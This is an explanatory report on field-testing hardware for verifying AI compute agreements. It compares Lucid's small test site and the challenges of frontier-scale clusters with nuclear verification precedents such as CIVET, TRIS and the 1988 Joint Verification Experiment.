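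The test site is a real building with cable routes, access controls and maintenance windows. Researchers could use it to find out whether a guard notices an extra cable or how often routine maintenance disturbs a seal, but not whether a sensor can tell training from inference. Lucid itself says the site is unsuitable for measuring the signatures of large AI jobs.

The Sunnyvale facility could still be used to measure how often the devices raise false alarms. Twenty devices left there for 18 months would provide the 30 device-years needed to show that each averages no more than one false alarm in ten years. The two servers at the institute would provide only three device-years in the same time. But without GPUs, the devices in Sunnyvale would not experience the heat, vibration and sudden changes in power that AI work produces, so the false alarm rate in real use could be higher.

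Nexithon Technologies mentions that Lucid hosts a research cluster where outside safety groups can use frontier hardware. Lucid may therefore have expanded the offer since, though the article doesn't connect the cluster to Sunnyvale.

### From 16 GPUs to a frontier cluster

Lucid acknowledges that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack", that the system can't check undeclared hardware, and that it can limit and measure side channels but not eliminate them. Lucid calls scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators an unsolved problem. It thinks the hardest parts are the number of devices in the data path and making sure each one has been installed correctly.

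Large H100 clusters usually have about one fast network card per GPU, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need around 100,000 of Lucid's cards, plus 12,500 control boards. If an inspector took half an hour to check each device, the first inspection would take about 56,000 hours, or 28 person-years. That is affordable for a cluster that costs billions of dollars. But if the installers made a mistake with one device in a thousand, more than 110 would be faulty, and the verifier would have to work out which faults were accidental.

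A test with 16 GPUs would need almost no repairs. At the rate of interruptions that Meta recorded while training Llama 3, the institute would have about four in 18 months, whereas a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 a day. A dishonest technician could disguise tampering as a repair much more easily in the large cluster than at the test site, where opening a server would be rare enough for everyone to remember.

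Proving which model is loaded also gets harder as the model is spread over more chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enclaves as better suited to limited checks on a single GPU than to whole frontier training runs, at least until manufacturers offer confidential computing that works across a cluster. A test on two servers can show whether attestation survives an attack on a few GPUs, but not whether thousands of chips can jointly attest to one training run.

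The largest planned sites would have well over 100,000 chips. OpenAI intends to lease a data center in Ohio with 1.5 million, according to Boursorama's *Un million et demi de puces et une garantie de 105 milliards* (2026). That is nearly 94,000 times as many as Lucid plans to test. A sensible next step would be to test a cluster of several hundred GPUs, large enough that one job could span many servers and technicians would need to make repairs every few days.

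## How nuclear inspection equipment was tested before use

Even a successful test at Lucid's host institute might not convince a rival state whose experts did not take part. American and Soviet weapons scientists faced a similar problem in the 1980s, and some builders of AI verification hardware model their work on what those scientists did. Amodo cites Project Vela, an American research program on detecting nuclear explosions, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

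### Authentication and certification

An inspector can measure the radiation from a container to check whether it holds a nuclear warhead. But a detailed measurement could also reveal the warhead's design, which its owner has to keep secret. Engineers therefore use an information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures that takes the measurement and gives the inspector only a simple result.

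Both the inspector and the host have to trust the equipment. The inspector authenticates it to gain confidence that its results are genuine, and the host certifies it to make sure that it leaks no secrets. Either would be easy alone, because the host could certify a box that always showed a green light, and the inspector could authenticate one that displayed the whole measurement.

Inspectors brought their own radiation detectors under the INF and START treaties on nuclear missiles. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) argue in *Trusted Radiation Identification System* that the host has to supply any device that measures warhead secrets, because protecting those secrets takes priority. The inspector then has to authenticate a machine that belongs to the party under inspection. A verifier who relied on secure enclaves in a prover's own chips would be in the same position.

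### CIVET's single circuit board

Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, proposed an early information barrier in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (1988) and built a prototype in the early 1990s. Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues (2001), in *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*, describe how it worked:

1. A germanium detector picked up gamma rays from the item, and a converter turned the energy of each ray into a number.
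2. A processor counted the rays at each energy to produce a spectrum, which could contain secret design information.
3. The program compared the spectrum with a template, a stored measurement of a known item.
4. The inspector saw only whether the item had passed.

The designers kept the hardware simple enough for an outsider to check. CIVET had one custom circuit board with a variant of the Intel 80186, a processor from the early 1980s. It had no operating system, and all its memory was on four removable cards, one each for the program, the inspector's security codes, the host's template, and working memory, which lost its contents when the power went off.

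CIVET checked each 16-bit word of its program against a code of up to 8 bits on the inspector's card before running it, and stopped if they didn't match. Because an 8-bit code has 256 possible values and a 16-bit word has 65,536, about 256 different words could pass at each position. The check would catch most accidental errors, but a skilled cheat might find harmful instructions that passed. As a stronger safeguard, both sides would compile the agreed source code separately and compare the resulting programs byte by byte. Inspectors would check the chips by taking apart a random sample from a large batch.

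A Russian team led by the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics reviewed the design from the viewpoints of a guard protecting secrets and a violator trying to steal them or falsify the result. The team considered memory chips disguised as capacitors, a radiation source hidden behind a wall, and a radioactive label that could trigger a false answer. Its suggestions included measuring the voltage with the power off to reveal a hidden battery.

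The Russians liked the simple hardware, the detailed documentation and the lack of an operating system. They wanted further study of places where someone could hide extra functions. They also wanted further study of the commercial compilers and software libraries, because they had no description of how these worked. None of the AI prototypes has publicly had a review like this by a rival's experts. But this was a review of the design, and Vanier and colleagues don't report any attempt to break a working unit.

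### TRIS and the limits of a match

Sandia National Laboratories, another US government laboratory, completed the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) in 2001. It sorts gamma rays into only 17 broad energy bands, subtracts the background radiation and compares the result with a template. In simplified form, the comparison is

χ² = (1/17) × the sum over all bands of (measurement − template)² / variance

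The variance is the square of the expected uncertainty in each band. If the differences are about as large as expected, the result is close to 1. TRIS confirms the item if the result is below 4, so the differences can typically be up to twice as large as expected. Choosing the cutoff involves the same trade-off as it does for GPU fingerprints. A match shows only that the item resembles the one used to make the template, so if the host had presented a fake then, similar fakes would pass later.

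TRIS has two processors separated by a steel plate. The "red" one handles the secret measurement, and the "black" one communicates with the inspector. During a measurement, they can exchange only numbers that stand for preset messages, sent as light through pinholes in the plate. Both processors are inside a welded steel case. A scanner takes about 10 minutes to identify the case by the random crystal patterns in its welds and check it for holes.

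The inspector can also enter a number and have TRIS calculate a hash of its firmware, then compare the hash with one from an identical unit known to be sound. Altered firmware could in principle keep a copy of the original and hash that instead, so the inspector still needs to check the hardware.

Sandia's engineers finished a second version of the Trusted Radiation Identification System in 2011 and have since developed a third. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* describes the third version as easier to authenticate and certify. But *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, written more than 20 years after the first version, calls trust in the measurement system "a major challenge".

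### Exercises, but apparently no binding inspection

American officials used CIVET on warheads and warhead components in several exercises and demonstrations, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999). Sandia demonstrated a forerunner of TRIS in 1997, though it ran on a laptop and had no tamper detection. There appears to be no public record of inspectors using CIVET or TRIS in a binding inspection. On the five-stage scale for AI prototypes, both would be at the second stage, bench demonstration.

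The reason may be political. Hays (2019) explains in *MIT scientists build bomb test to ensure nuclear disarmament compliance* that arms treaties have required countries to remove missiles and bombers from service, but not to destroy the warheads. Inspectors therefore had little need for a device that could confirm a warhead's identity. Builders of AI hardware could likewise finish a sound device and find that no agreement requires it.

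Close allies can test such equipment more freely. The United States and the United Kingdom have held increasingly realistic exercises in monitoring warhead dismantlement, and the U.S. Department of Energy (2017) attributes these to a 1958 agreement that lets the two countries share classified weapons information. Two allied governments could test AI monitors on each other's servers and let the testers see the information the devices are meant to hide. They would find many faults, but a rival would still want to do its own tests.

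### Two explosions in 1988

The Joint Verification Experiment involved two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they were complying, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty, and several senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough.

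The Reagan administration wanted to estimate the yield of nuclear explosions with CORRTEX, which requires a cable in a hole about 10 meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the end nearest the explosion. Instruments measure how quickly the cable shortens, and analysts calculate an estimate from that speed and the properties of the rock. The Soviets preferred seismometers, which can measure an explosion from far away. Robert Barker, an American negotiator, told the Los Angeles Times, "We want to show them that CORRTEX does everything we say it does" (*May Set Precedent on Verification*).

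American and Soviet weapons specialists met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the two governments agreed on a joint experiment, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They exploded one device in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and another at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on September 14, and both sides took measurements at each site. The Americans flew 130,000 pounds (59 metric tons) of CORRTEX equipment to the Soviet Union, according to a caption in the center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site*.

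On the day of the second explosion, before anyone could have analyzed that test thoroughly, the White House announced that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The experiment still helped end the deadlock. The two governments agreed on a detailed verification protocol, and the treaty entered into force on December 11, 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) attributes the ratification to the experiment's success.

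van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, are more critical. They argue that well-calibrated seismometers would have been about as accurate, and that CORRTEX was useless against secret tests because someone had to install it beforehand. In their view, some American officials liked it because the negotiations delayed a complete test ban. If so, a joint trial can show that two rivals are able to work together without showing that they chose the best instrument.

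The protocol's inspection rights applied only to tests held at least 200 days after the treaty entered into force, or from late June 1991. The last Soviet test was in October 1990, so the Americans never had a chance to use those rights.

### Two identical sets of equipment

The protocol's rules on equipment, reproduced in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1974), are the most useful part for AI hardware. The verifying country supplied the CORRTEX equipment, so the host's main worry was spying. The procedure was as follows:

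1. Before the first use, the verifier handed over a set of equipment with circuit diagrams. The host had up to 45 days to inspect every component and list anything unacceptable.
2. Before a test, the verifier delivered two identical sets of the main recording equipment in sealed containers.
3. The host chose one set for use and added its own seals. It could then inspect the other set alone for up to 30 days.
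4. The two sides mixed the sensing cables from both sets at random before the host chose which ones to use.
5. The verifier could accompany the chosen equipment to the test site. Each side could check its own seals before removing them, with the other side watching.
6. After the test, the host could inspect the used equipment alone for another 30 days.
7. The verifier could store equipment in the host's country for the next test, in a place that the host chose and guarded under agreed conditions.

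The third step works like Aumann and Lindell's protocol, in which one party opens some copies to check the rest. If the verifier hid a listening device in one of the two sets, the host would have a 50% chance of choosing that set for inspection. If the verifier did this in each of five tests, the host would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of inspecting at least one altered set, but would still have to recognize the alteration.

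A host that inspects the equipment can also learn how to defeat it. The protocol limited this risk by requiring the host to return each set on time and in its original condition. That requirement would not work for AI monitors, which would stay in the host's building for years.

### A reading over the limit

CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, according to a newspaper report that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140. The American negotiator said neither side had a problem with the result. The Reagan administration had estimated that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a true yield of 140 kilotons could have produced a reading of up to 182. The two countries had also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

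Earlier seismic readings had made Soviet tests look too large. Hot rock beneath the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so a Soviet explosion produced a stronger signal than an American one of the same size. When analysts applied a formula based on Nevada tests to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons. In 1977 an Air Force scientific panel accepted that readings of Soviet tests needed a correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. Largely as a result, American governments repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations between 1981 and 1990, although the readings were consistent with compliance.

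A similar mistake could happen with AI servers if a verifier calibrated a power monitor on one kind of work and used it on another. Combining several methods would help only in part. Van der Vink and Paine give a formula for the combined uncertainty, which can be written as

F = K^(1/√Z)

where K is the uncertainty factor of each method and Z is the number of independent methods. If each is accurate to within a factor of 2, three together are accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. But this reduces only random errors. To correct a shared bias, the verifier needs measurements of known quantities, such as the test yields that the two superpowers exchanged in 1988. For AI, the parties could run jobs of known size on each other's servers.

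The protocol also set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet if either country asked it to discuss compliance. The two sides could argue their cases there, but there was no judge to settle disputes. Cankaya calls for procedures that draw on weapons inspection, and cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence. One possible procedure is to repeat a failed check on another machine, then have both sides open the monitor together, with a deadline for each step.

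### What AI prototypes have yet to go through

| Test | Nuclear example | AI prototypes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Joint design | American and Soviet specialists planned the 1988 experiment together | No rival government has publicly helped to design one |
| Inspection by the rival's experts | Russian review of CIVET; 45 days to inspect CORRTEX equipment | Quarkslab's audit of BlindAI; Lucid's planned red team, which will write its own test plan |
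| Random selection of units for teardown | The host's choice between two identical sets | None reported |
| Custody between visits | Seals from both sides and agreed storage | No published procedure tested by rival parties |
| Procedure for disputed alarms | Consultative commission and an allowance for slight breaches | Proposed, but not agreed |

Random selection would be the easiest of these to try now. A builder could deliver six identical monitors, let the host choose two to take apart, and install the other four. The same trial could test the custody rules by having both sides seal the spare units and check the seals after several months. Neither test would need a treaty or a large cluster.

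### Where the comparison weakens

AI servers are much more complex than nuclear inspection equipment. The original 80186 processor had about 55,000 transistors, and an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion, about 1.5 million times as many. Inspectors would therefore learn less from taking a few servers apart, especially since a factory could hide a change too small for them to find. A network tap or control board could be much simpler than the server it monitors, so comparing it to nuclear inspection equipment is fairer.

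AI hardware also changes faster. The Russian team was still studying CIVET about a decade after Brookhaven developed it, and Sandia took another ten years to produce the second version of TRIS. AI chips last around three years, so a review that slow would finish after the hardware was out of use. The treaty's inspection periods of 30 to 45 days would be manageable, as long as a new chip didn't require a completely new monitor.

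Another difference is that the two governments controlled the bombs and the test sites, whereas private companies own most large AI data centers. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compares 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, with possible AI equivalents. One tool is a complete list of the nuclear material at a site. The AI equivalent is a list of all the hardware in a data center, which Krawec rates low on feasibility because no central body can make companies provide it. Without such a list, an inspector can't draw a random sample of the equipment.

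A secret data center is also harder to detect than a large nuclear test, because it gives no signal comparable to the seismic waves from an explosion. Seismic stations around the world can pick up a 150-kiloton explosion, so a country could not easily avoid CORRTEX by testing a large bomb somewhere else.

In other ways, AI hardware is easier to test. Only people with security clearances could examine a warhead measurement, but a builder can give an AI monitor and a server running a public model to any competent attacker. Attackers can also try hundreds of times, whereas the Joint Verification Experiment consisted of two explosions.
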